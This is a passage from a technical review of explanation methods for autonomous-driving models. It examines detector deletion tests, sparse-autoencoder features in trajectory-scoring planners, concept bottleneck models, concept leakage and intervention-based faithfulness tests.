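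The audit found this pattern after dividing each dataset's detections into three equal groups by confidence. The last column shows the average area divided by the average f₀, as a rough correction.

| Dataset | Confidence | Average f₀ | Average area | Area ÷ f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
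| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

Judged by the raw areas, explanations seem to become much less faithful as confidence rises, but most of that trend disappears after the division. Across all 600 pedestrians, the rank correlation between area and f₀ was 0.76. However, dividing each detection's own area by its f₀ is unreliable because an f₀ near zero magnifies tiny fluctuations.

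Florez-Zela instead sorted the detections into five bands of f₀ and compared the datasets within each band. In the three middle bands, where f₀ lay between 0.2 and 0.8, PIE's areas were larger by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. All three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In these bands, a random pedestrian from PIE has about a 70% chance of having a larger area than one from JAAD in the same band. The lowest and highest bands showed no clear difference.

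For Eigen-CAM, the differences in two of the middle bands were about as large (0.040 and 0.061) but too uncertain to be significant. Its average area was 0.350, compared with 0.112 for D-RISE. The deletion test favours D-RISE, as it favoured the grey-patch method, because D-RISE also works by covering pixels.

Matching on f₀ makes the curves start at the same height, but it doesn't control for how easily the detector stops recognising a pedestrian when pixels are removed, whichever pixels they are. Pedestrians in PIE might remain recognisable for longer because of their size, the lighting or how much of them is visible. The audit checked size and visibility in too few cases to rule this out. So the score still changes with the domain after matching, but the cause could be the heatmaps or the detector.

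The same problem has appeared in detectors of faked images. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), deletion curves ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other measure, because the better detectors started with scores close to 1. The paper's alternative removes one patch at a time and checks whether the patches with the highest importance also have the largest effect. Comparing ranks avoids the dependence on the size of the starting score. But when the score is capped near 1, removing a single patch may still barely change it, just as removing a pedestrian may barely change a car's braking when the light is red.

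### Perception compared with driving decisions

The traffic-sign study varies the training and the pedestrian audit varies the domain, but neither also uses the same network for a driving task. Comparing their scores with those of driving models would therefore not separate the effect of the task from the effects of different images, networks and explanation methods. A sign also fills much more of a cropped picture than of a street scene, so even a uniform heatmap would assign the sign a larger share of the importance in the cropped picture.

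Sielemann and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the task, although they study only perception. They compared networks that had to distinguish all 82 types of sign with ones that had to distinguish only 25 types of the same shape, and tested both on the same pictures. The narrower task raised the share of importance on the sign by 0.03 to 0.08. For ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Their explanation is that a sign's outline helps to identify it only if other signs have different shapes, and a network has to look at the background to see the outline.

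These figures come from Kernel SHAP, which blanks out many combinations of image blocks and estimates how much each block contributes. Other changes had larger effects. With all 82 types, the share was 0.63 for ConvNeXt-Small and 0.73 for ResNet-50. Replacing Kernel SHAP with Grad-CAM raised ResNet-50's share to 0.92 but lowered ConvNeXt-Small's to 0.59. The narrower task also used less training data, 12,500 images instead of 41,000, so comparing the two tasks doesn't fully isolate the effect of the task itself.

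## Two planners that score candidate trajectories

Some driving models rate many possible paths and follow the one with the best rating. An engineer can ask why such a planner preferred one path to another, whereas a steering angle has no natural alternative to compare it with. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) looks for the reasons behind these preferences in two planners, GTRS and iPad, by breaking down their internal numbers into features that people can name. GTRS has a separate output head (a small network that produces one output) for each part of the score, such as collisions or traffic lights, while iPad's scorer outputs one overall number.

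### How the planners rate a path

Both planners learn to predict how well a path would score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, NAVSIM simulates the car following the path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original score is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP is the car's progress, from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 if the car is never within a second of a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. An extended version, EPDMS, adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and a second measure of comfort. It also doesn't count any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene.

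Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the scorer of GTRS (*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*) on 16,384 fixed paths, leaving out a random half in each batch. During driving, the scorer rates 8,192 fixed paths plus 100 that a second network generates for the scene. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with 64 rough paths and refines them four times, each time collecting image features from the places the car would occupy. It then rates the final 64.

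Suppose a van blocks the lane and a planner considers three paths:

| Path | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep forward behind the van | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pass the van over the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass the van and hit an oncoming car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect overall scorer outputs 0 for both of the last two paths, so an engineer can't tell from the output that one leaves the road and the other causes a crash. Separate heads show the difference directly.

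iPad isn't completely silent about its reasons. For each path, it also predicts whether the car would stay on the road and where the first vehicle it might hit would be. But these predictions don't feed into the score. Like the objectification branch in SOB, they only shape the features that the scorer shares, so iPad could predict that a path stays on the road and still give it a low score because of the kerb.

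There is little sign that separate heads reduce accuracy. iPad scores 91.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, and *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.0 for a planner with separate heads, though with a larger image network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, since the planners differ in almost everything else. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, most of iPad's advantage came from the way it collects image features, which raised its score from 79.4 to 89.8.

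### Learning a dictionary of features

A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks learn more features than they have numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. Researchers train this small network on the internal activity of a trained model, and it rebuilds that activity from a few entries in a learned dictionary.

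Motzkus and Bernhard attached theirs just before the scorer, where the planner has one list of numbers, x, for each candidate path. An encoder E turns x into a list of feature strengths, and a top-k step keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is multiplied by the dictionary D to give the reconstruction x̂ = Dz. Training minimises the average squared error over N paths:

L = (1 ÷ N) × sum over p of ‖xₚ − x̂ₚ‖²

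An extra term revives features that have stopped responding to anything.

Suppose x has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If x = (3, 4) and k = 1, the autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Without the third entry, the best it could do is 4 × (0, 1), with a squared error of 9. When k is small, the loss therefore favors a dictionary with an entry for each pattern that occurs often, whether or not the pattern means something to people.

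Researchers name an autoencoder's features after it has learned them, whereas some other models predict concepts fixed in advance. Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes in which each feature was strongest, and grouped features that tend to be active together. One group responds to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles. They also traced a path's score back to the camera image through one feature at a time, producing a heatmap for each. They warn that these heatmaps can mislead, because a feature may represent lighting or the whole layout of a scene, and because the convolutional layers in GTRS tend to highlight the centre of the image regardless of the feature.

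In one scene, feature 162, which Motzkus and Bernhard associate with yellow markings at left turns, was strongly active, but its contribution to the chosen path was negative because the car was going straight. An ordinary heatmap of the scene could not show this much. Other feature names are less certain. Motzkus and Bernhard interpret features 191 and 170 as the same car ahead at two moments shown side by side in the input. But Li and colleagues describe the GTRS input as a front view joined to cropped left and right views, all from the same moment. Unless Motzkus and Bernhard used a different input, the two features must differ in some other way.

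Removing inputs gave a clearer result. Switching off iPad's rear camera changed none of the features, so the planner apparently learned to ignore it.

### The size of the dictionary

Motzkus and Bernhard trained autoencoders of several sizes on GTRS and ran the planner with each one in place, so that the scorer received x̂ instead of x. These are the results for the standard design:

| Features | Active at once (k) | Explained variance | Ego correlation | EPDMS |
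|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.710 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.552 |
| No autoencoder | – | – | – | 0.524 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction preserves. Ego correlation is their test of whether features are cleanly separated. They find the feature that correlates best with each of the car's speed, acceleration and route command, and average the strengths of those correlations. A high value means that each quantity has a single feature that tracks it. They chose the dictionary with 256 features, which scored best on both measures, and suggest that larger dictionaries spread the same information over several features.

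Ego correlation covers only a few quantities, all of them inputs to the planner. It doesn't show whether "red light" and "car ahead" have separate features. The chosen dictionary size also seems inconsistent with the reason for using a dictionary. Motzkus and Bernhard describe a dictionary with more entries than x has numbers, but they also give 256 as a suitable length for x. If the layer in GTRS has that length, the chosen dictionary has no room for extra overlapping features.

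Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries on three models that both plan a path and predict how a scene will develop. One dictionary design reconstructed the models' activity less accurately than a standard autoencoder, but its features matched labelled objects and relations better.

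Surprisingly, the 128-feature dictionary in the table preserves more of x than the 64-feature one, but the car drives worse with it. The largest dictionary raises the driving score above that of the untouched planner, although nobody removed any feature. This is probably because the planner picks one path from thousands of similar ones. If two paths have predicted scores of 0.81 and 0.80, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. Losing less than 2% of the variation can therefore change the driving considerably, for better or worse.

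### Replacing a feature's value

To find out whether a feature influences a head, Motzkus and Bernhard replace its value with its average and measure how much the head's output changes:

I(h, i) = average over z of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

Here f_h is the output of head h, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and z̄ᵢ is its average over the dataset. The test is an intervention, so a large value shows that the head responds to the feature. To save time, they first estimate all the effects from gradients, then run the exact test only for the largest estimates.

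Replacing a feature with its average gives a different result from setting it to zero. Suppose a feature has values of 0, 0, 0 and 4 in four scenes, and a head outputs 0.9 − 0.1z, where z is the feature's value. The average is 1, so replacing each value with 1 changes the output by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, a mean change of 0.15. Setting the feature to zero changes only the last scene's output, by 0.4, a mean change of 0.10. Replacing with the average therefore partly measures the effect of adding the feature to scenes where it was absent.

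Motzkus and Bernhard applied the test to features that respond to a car ahead. These features affected every head examined, including the one for progress, which makes sense because the car in front limits how far the vehicle can go. One of them, feature 58, also affected the head for traffic-light compliance. The researchers attribute this to a learned correlation, since a car close in front often means a queue at a junction. If they are right, the planner may misjudge a red light when no other car is waiting at it.

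The intervention is evidence that feature 58 is linked to the head, but not that "car ahead" is the right name for the feature. It might respond specifically to queues at traffic lights, which would make the link sensible. Traffic lights and signs are common enough for this to matter. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found at least one light or sign in 65% of the scenes in NAVSIM's standard test set. Removing the car from an image but keeping the light, and then removing the light but keeping the car, would distinguish between the two readings.

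The effect may also be small. Motzkus and Bernhard keep a link if its effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect on the same head, so the strongest feature for each head always passes, even if no feature changes that head's output much.

### Heads that score the absence of a violation

Another peculiarity of the traffic-light head is that it gives its highest score when there is no traffic light in the scene. A high score from this head, or from the heads for collisions and the drivable area, means that the planner found no sign of a violation. Many explanation methods look for whatever makes an output large. Applied to the traffic-light head, they might return a motorway, a car park and a country lane, which have only the absence of traffic lights in common.

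Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe the general problem in image classifiers. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activity. Standard heatmaps can't show this in an image where the concept is missing, because there is nothing to highlight. Instead, they look for inputs that minimise a unit's activity, and compute heatmaps for a class on images of other classes.

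A similar remedy is easy to apply to a planner that scores thousands of paths, because it also scores the bad ones. When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated their test on paths likely to hit the car in front, the "car ahead" features influenced the collision heads much more than they had for the chosen paths. An explanation of only the chosen path would have understated how much the planner relies on those features.

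For future planners, Motzkus and Bernhard suggest training the heads to score violations instead of compliance, then inverting the scores. Suppose a head's compliance score is σ(4 − 6r), where σ(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ), and r is 1 if the path runs a red light and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.98 without a violation and 0.12 with one. A violation head would output 0.02 and 0.88, so its highest scores would all come from paths that run red lights, which are the paths an engineer wants to see.

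However, the change may not make the network itself any easier to understand. Since σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), reversing the signs in the last layer turns a compliance head into a violation head without changing the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and the features before that layer can be identical. The benefit is that standard tools give readable results, and an engineer can get much of this benefit from an existing planner by reversing the sign of the output before applying those tools.

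### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, which they took as a sign of possibly harmful behaviour, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. They used NAVSIM to score the paths that the edited planner chose. The last column shows the range that Li and colleagues published for their single GTRS models on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes.

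| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed | Published GTRS models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 | – |
| Original NAVSIM score | 0.605 | 0.690 | – |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | 0.695–0.811 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | 0.860–0.991 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.879–0.989 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | 0.888–0.982 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.896–0.998 |
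| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | 0.985–0.998 |

The planner without an autoencoder had an EPDMS of 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score by 0.028, so the 0.096 gain from that lower score is an improvement of 0.069 over the original planner. This improvement required no retraining, and most of the safety measures rose together.

Progress fell by 0.10, and the scoring formula penalizes cautious driving only lightly. A path with no faults and no progress scores 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58, almost as much as the 0.605 the planner averaged before the edit. Giving the progress head less weight might have produced a similar improvement without a dictionary. Motzkus and Bernhard don't test this alternative, which would show whether the three features capture something more specific than a preference for fast paths.

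They report results on "the NAVSIM evaluation dataset" but don't say which scenes they used to choose the features, so they may have used the same scenes for choosing and scoring. This matters because 256 features can form about 2.8 million sets of three, and some sets will raise the score on any given collection of scenes by luck. They also report no test with three random features. Changing the size of the dictionary moved the score by up to 0.134, more than the edit did, so a random edit might sometimes help too. Outsiders can't easily check, as Tao and colleagues found no public code or trained autoencoders for the study as of November 2026.

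The starting point was also weak. With the autoencoder, about a quarter of the planned paths left the drivable area, far more than in any of the published models. Even after the edit, the result is slightly worse than their range. The scenes may differ, but the edit could be fixing a fault that a better-trained GTRS wouldn't have.

The reason for choosing feature 177 conflicts with the point about absence. A compliance head should give a low score when it detects a violation, so a feature that lowers several of these scores may be a useful warning of danger. Removing this one happened to improve the NAVSIM score, but an engineer following the same rule could delete a working detector. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence and don't name them, so the improvement isn't evidence that other features are named correctly.

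They describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM isn't a closed-loop test. Guo and colleagues compared 20 saved versions of iPad on recorded scenes and in a closed-loop simulator. Versions with better collision and time-to-collision scores on the recordings tended to drive worse in the simulator, while those with more progress tended to drive better. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because road users in the recordings can't react. The edit to GTRS improved both safety scores and lowered progress, so its effect in a closed-loop test could be quite different.

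### Feature edits with controls

Tao and colleagues edited features in 16 cases where a planner's path led to a collision. Their features are blocks of up to four directions, so an edit can add or remove a direction within a block. In 11 cases, the edited planner avoided causing a collision in all three runs, and in six of those it also passed every other driving check in all three. They chose and tested each edit on the same scene, changing only the random noise used to generate the path, so the results show that edits can prevent these collisions but not that the same edits would help in other scenes.

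Some edits were compared with random ones. In one scene, adding a chosen direction in a block associated with cars made the planner slow down behind a truck, while three random directions from the same block still led to a crash. In another scene, one of three random alternatives also avoided the collision. The successful edits were also very large. In the first scene, the change was about ten times as large as the planner's original activity at that layer, which makes it hard to infer what the feature does in normal driving.

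Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested the names given to a planner's features by changing the camera image. The planner uses one camera and rates 50 paths. They edited green lights to red, added stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened each of those features directly and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that rises when a light turns red stands for "stop", strengthening it should make the car brake. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to an edited image and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

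Their features also helped a small add-on network choose better paths, reducing the average error by 3.44%. The add-on achieved 80% of that improvement using the planner's raw numbers instead, so most of the benefit didn't depend on having a dictionary.

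## Models that predict reasons together with actions

The features in the GTRS dictionary were named after training. Engineers can also choose the names before training, label training scenes with them, and train a model to output "stop" together with a reason such as "obstacle: person". How much the reason reveals about the decision depends on where in the network the model computes the reason.

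In a side-by-side design, the network H turns the image x into features h. One head then computes the action from these features and another computes the reasons:

h = H(x), action = a(h), reasons = r(h)

In a concept bottleneck, the network first computes a score for each named concept, and then computes the action from those scores alone:

c = g(x), action = f(c)

Like iPad's extra predictions, the reasons in a side-by-side model don't feed into the decision. If the model correctly gives a pedestrian as its reason, this shows that h contains information about the pedestrian, but not that the action head uses it. For example, if the action head relies on the painted stripes of a crossing, the model can output "obstacle: person" and still drive on when a pedestrian steps off the kerb where there are no stripes.

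In a true bottleneck, the last step uses only the concept scores, so two scenes with the same scores must lead to the same action. However, the scores may not mean what their names suggest.

### BDD-OIA and the weight on reasons

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard dataset for this task in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 22,924 five-second clips from BDD-100K, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers labelled four actions (moving forward, stopping or slowing down, and turning or changing lane to the left or right) and 21 reasons. Several actions can be available at once, as in BDD-3AA. Six of the reasons explain why the car can't move to one side, such as "solid line on the left".

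Their network starts from a frozen object detector. A selector keeps the ten objects that seem most relevant, and the layers after it predict actions and reasons from those objects and the overall scene. The loss function is

L = L_A + λL_E

where L_A is the binary cross-entropy summed over the four actions, L_E is the same for the 21 reasons, and λ is the weight on reasons. The table gives F1 scores for different values of λ. The last row is a baseline calculated from how often each action is available in the dataset.

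| Weight on reasons (λ) | Forward | Stop | Left | Right | Mean of the four actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.63 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Reasons only | – | – | – | – | – | 0.42 |
| Always answering "available" | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 | – |

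Training the network to predict reasons as well made its action predictions more accurate, especially for moving left, where the network trained on actions alone barely beat the constant answer. Xu and colleagues point out that left and right have the fewest examples, so the extra labels help most there to prevent overfitting. The lane reasons are also closely tied to those two actions, since "no lane on the left" nearly determines whether the car can go left. As with SOB's object labels, the gain may come simply from having more labels, so it doesn't show that the trained network uses the reasons it outputs to choose its actions.

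The gain was much smaller in a later model from Hosseini Azad and colleagues. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased mean action F1 from 0.698 to 0.709, perhaps because their network already predicted actions much better without reasons.

### Telling the reason head what the model decided

Hosseini Azad and colleagues object that the reason head in earlier models explains a decision it has no access to. Their own model combines features from three layers of a ResNet-50, so that it can respond to both small and large objects, and an attention module then weights the channels and locations. The action head outputs four probabilities, which the model appends to the features entering the reason head:

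reasons = r(h, a(h))

The next table gives their comparison on BDD-OIA. Overall F1 is an average over images, and mean F1 is macro F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. One of the two bottleneck results comes from the standard bottleneck design. The other comes from *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), which extends that design by adding unnamed concepts to the named ones.

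| Model | Mean action F1 | Overall action F1 | Mean reason F1 | Overall reason F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, side by side | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.208 | 0.422 |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues, decision-aware | 0.707 | 0.710 | 0.384 | 0.551 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.292 | 0.412 |
| Bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.342 | 0.522 |

The decision-aware model predicts reasons best but predicts actions slightly worse than Xu's model. The same was true on nu-AR, a set of 1,502 images from another city-driving dataset with the same kinds of labels. Its overall reason F1 there was 0.584, against 0.396 for Xu's model, but its overall action F1 was 0.739, against 0.777.

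Its accuracy varies widely between reasons. On BDD-OIA, F1 was 0.795 for a traffic light that requires stopping and zero for three reasons with fewer than 170 examples each. (Anyone comparing such scores should check the order of the labels first. Xu and colleagues list 5,255 examples of a rider as an obstacle, while Hosseini Azad and colleagues give that number for traffic lights and list 233 riders.)

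The added link runs only from the action to the reasons, so it can make the two more consistent without making the reasons more faithful. If cars in the training data usually stop for red lights, the reason head can learn to output "traffic light" whenever the probability of stopping is high, even when the model stopped because of something else. The head seems to benefit from knowing the action. In networks trained only to predict reasons, overall reason F1 was 0.607 with the correct actions as input and 0.542 with predicted ones. A simple test would be to keep the image, replace "stop" with "forward" in the reason head's input, and see which reasons change. Any that do are partly justifications of whatever action the head receives.

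One of the model's failures illustrates the first objection to side-by-side reasons, that they can be right without affecting the action. In a rainy scene, the model correctly reports an obstacle on the left but still predicts that the car can turn left. Hosseini Azad and colleagues also show a Grad-CAM heatmap of the scene with the obstacle highlighted, but their heatmaps explain a sum of the action and reason scores, each with a weight of 0.5. The obstacle may be highlighted just because the reason head uses it, even if the action head doesn't. Separate heatmaps for the two heads would be more informative.

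A more direct test would change the shared features, h. If the reason head's last step is a weighted sum w·h, replacing h with h − (w·h ÷ w·w)w sets that sum to zero. If the action stays the same, it didn't depend on the quantity that produced the reason. If the action changes, one still has to compare the change with the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same length.

### The Joint F1 score

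Hosseini Azad and colleagues also propose a metric for whether a model makes the right decision for the right reason. Of the 84 possible pairs of an action and a reason, they accept 33 as logical, such as "stop" with "traffic sign". For each image j, let Jⱼ be the set of valid pairs in the human labels and Ĵⱼ the set in the model's output. Over N images,

overall Joint F1 = (1 ÷ N) × sum over j of F1(Ĵⱼ, Jⱼ)

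F1 for two sets is twice the number of pairs they share, divided by the total number of pairs in both. Suppose a car must stop for a red light and a person, so the labels contain two valid pairs:

| Model's output | Action F1 | Reason F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: traffic light, person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop: traffic light, traffic sign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stop: traffic sign | 1 | 0 | 0 |
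| Forward: traffic light, person | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neither "forward because of a red light" nor "forward because of a person in the way" is a valid pair, so the model gets no credit for recognising the red light and the person. This improves on scoring actions and reasons separately.

The decision-aware model scores 0.487, compared with 0.462 for NLE-DM, an earlier model. The score is an average that includes partial credit, although Hosseini Azad and colleagues interpret it as the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases. A model could average 0.5 by scoring 0.5 on every image, without being fully right on any of them. The action-reason pairs are also partly artificial, because the crowdworkers labelled actions and reasons in separate lists. "Obstacles on the left lane" forms a valid pair with moving forward, stopping and turning right, so one label can count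 more than once. Hosseini Azad and colleagues recommend that future datasets label the pairs directly.

Joint F1 doesn't measure faithfulness, because two entirely separate networks, one predicting actions and the other reasons, could together achieve a perfect score.

### Driving from 643 sentences

A concept bottleneck should rule out that possibility, since the action has to pass through the concepts. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, built one without labelling any concepts by hand:

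1. They asked GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenarios, each beginning with "a photo of", and added descriptions that people had written for scenes in the nuScenes dataset. After they removed duplicates, 643 sentences remained.
2. They used CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and sentences in the same space, to measure the similarity between each video frame and each sentence. These 643 similarities are the concept scores.
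3. A transformer reads the scores over time and predicts the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The fairest comparison is with a model that passes CLIP's image features directly to the same kind of transformer. The table gives average absolute errors, with distance errors in metres.

| Dataset and task | CLIP features, no concepts | Concept scores | Best model without concepts |
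|---|---|---|---|
| Comma2k19, steering | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Comma2k19, distance | 7.95 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| nuScenes, steering | 0.57 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| nuScenes, distance | 5.46 | 4.21 | 0.74 |

The bottleneck made steering worse and improved distance prediction, but distance prediction never matched that of the best model without concepts. Steering may have suffered because the sentences describe bends poorly. For example, "A photo of a car driving on a highway" fits both left-hand and right-hand bends. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) attributes the failure of some language-based video methods in driving to their poor handling of position and direction.

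The design also lets information bypass the concepts, because the transformer receives the car's recent speeds, steering angles and distances as well as the concept scores. With 48 randomly chosen concepts, the distance error on nuScenes was 0.02, or two centimetres. No set of 48 sentences describes a gap that precisely, so the prediction probably depends heavily on the distance history. Running the model with every concept score blanked would show how much it depends on that history.

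The full set of 643 concepts isn't narrow, either. CLIP describes an image with 512 numbers here, and a cosine similarity is a weighted sum of those numbers once they are scaled to unit length. If the 643 sentences are sufficiently varied, one could calculate the scaled image features exactly from the similarities. The later layers could then use anything that CLIP encodes, whatever the sentences mean. That is no longer possible with 100 concepts, which gave lower errors than 643 on both tasks and both datasets.

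Echterhoff and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the three most frequent top concepts in short clips were correct. By majority vote, workers judged at least one concept correct in 94% of nuScenes clips and 90% of Comma2k19 clips. Individual answers rated all three correct only 23% and 19% of the time, respectively. These ratings test whether the concepts describe the scene, which the concepts could do without affecting the prediction.

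### Hidden information in a concept score

Concept scores can leak, which means they carry information about the action that the concept itself doesn't contain. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the concept score Ĉ gives more information about the correct output Y than the true concept label C does.

Suppose every scene in a small test set contains a pedestrian, and the road is wet in half of them. Human drivers brake early on the wet road and late on the dry one. The label "pedestrian" is always 1, so it gives no information about when to brake. If the model's score for "pedestrian" is 0.9 on wet roads and 0.8 on dry ones, the score gives one bit of information about when to brake. The model is right every time that a pedestrian is present, but a display reading "pedestrian: 90%" would hide that the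 wet road caused the early braking.

High concept accuracy therefore can't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead tests how much better the model's concept scores predict the answer than the true labels of the same concepts do, and counts any advantage as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be passing other information through its concept layer. The paper found strong leakage in a bottleneck that, like Echterhoff's, needs no concept labels and uses continuous scores.

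One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before computing the action, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, rounding removes the leak, but the car can no longer brake early on a wet road. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting a model to its bottleneck can make it substantially less accurate. The BDD-OIA results fit this, since the plain bottleneck had the lowest action scores of the four models and adding unnamed concepts recovered part of the loss. Adding "wet road" to the concepts would be better in the example, but nobody can list everything that matters to a driver.

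### Testing CW-Net by intervention

CW-Net, the module whose output showed that a test car had not registered a cyclist, is a bottleneck in a planner that rates 146 candidate paths. Kenny and colleagues replaced the planner's final layer with a concept classifier and a layer that rates each path from the concept scores. They call the explanations causally faithful because the ratings depend only on these scores. Driving performance changed by less than 1%, but the classifier's predictions were often wrong, with an average F1 of 0.31.

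Such a small loss of performance suggests leakage. The planner has only eight or ten concepts, and a concept like "at an intersection" applies to the scene whichever path the car takes. Correct labels alone would leave many of the 146 paths tied. To choose among them as the original planner did, CW-Net probably relies on small differences in the scores that the concept names don't describe.

The road tests only partly support the explanations. When the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, the driver blamed the cone, while CW-Net's output indicated a stopped vehicle ahead that didn't exist. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which refuted the driver's theory but didn't prove CW-Net's explanation. Proving it would require lowering the "approaching stopped vehicle" score inside the planner and seeing whether the car drove on. In another test, the car stopped near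 parked vehicles, and the explanation came from a side-by-side variant whose concept classifier had no influence on the driving. That explanation was probably right, because the car started again after it was moved away from the parked vehicles, but the network's design provided no evidence for it.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, intervened on the concepts themselves. One of their tests uses CarRacing, a simple driving game with three concepts: left, right and straight. They take scenes with different labels, such as a left turn and a straight section, swap the concept scores between them one group at a time, and record how far the steering, throttle and brake outputs move. Each concept's share of the total effect is

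ρⱼ = size of concept j's effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all the effects

If the named concept explains the action, the concept that is present should have most of the effect.

| Model in CarRacing | Concept accuracy | Share of effect from the concept that is present | Squared error of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CCW-Net without extra loss terms | 92.4% | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
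| CCW-Net | 92.6% | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

CW-Net identifies the right concept nine times in ten, but that concept accounts for a third of the effect, the same share it would have if all three concepts contributed equally. In a flight simulator where two of four concepts are always present, those two together accounted for 50.0% of the effect, which also matches an equal split.

Rountree and colleagues propose CCW-Net as a remedy. It represents each concept as a vector, pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, and uses a final layer in which a zero vector contributes nothing. Extra loss terms penalise the model if, for instance, replacing an absent concept's vector changes the action. In CarRacing, nearly all of the improvement came from the architecture rather than the loss terms. CCW-Net's error in imitating the original driver was about 28 times CW-Net's, although both completed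 the track. The concept "left" doesn't specify how sharply to turn, so some of the precision in CW-Net's scores probably came from leaked information.

The test also assumes that an absent concept should have no effect, which is debatable for driving because the absence of a red light or a pedestrian is a good reason to go. A planner that based its decisions on such absences would score badly on the test, even if its concepts matched their names.

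### Pedestrians that the model calls red lights

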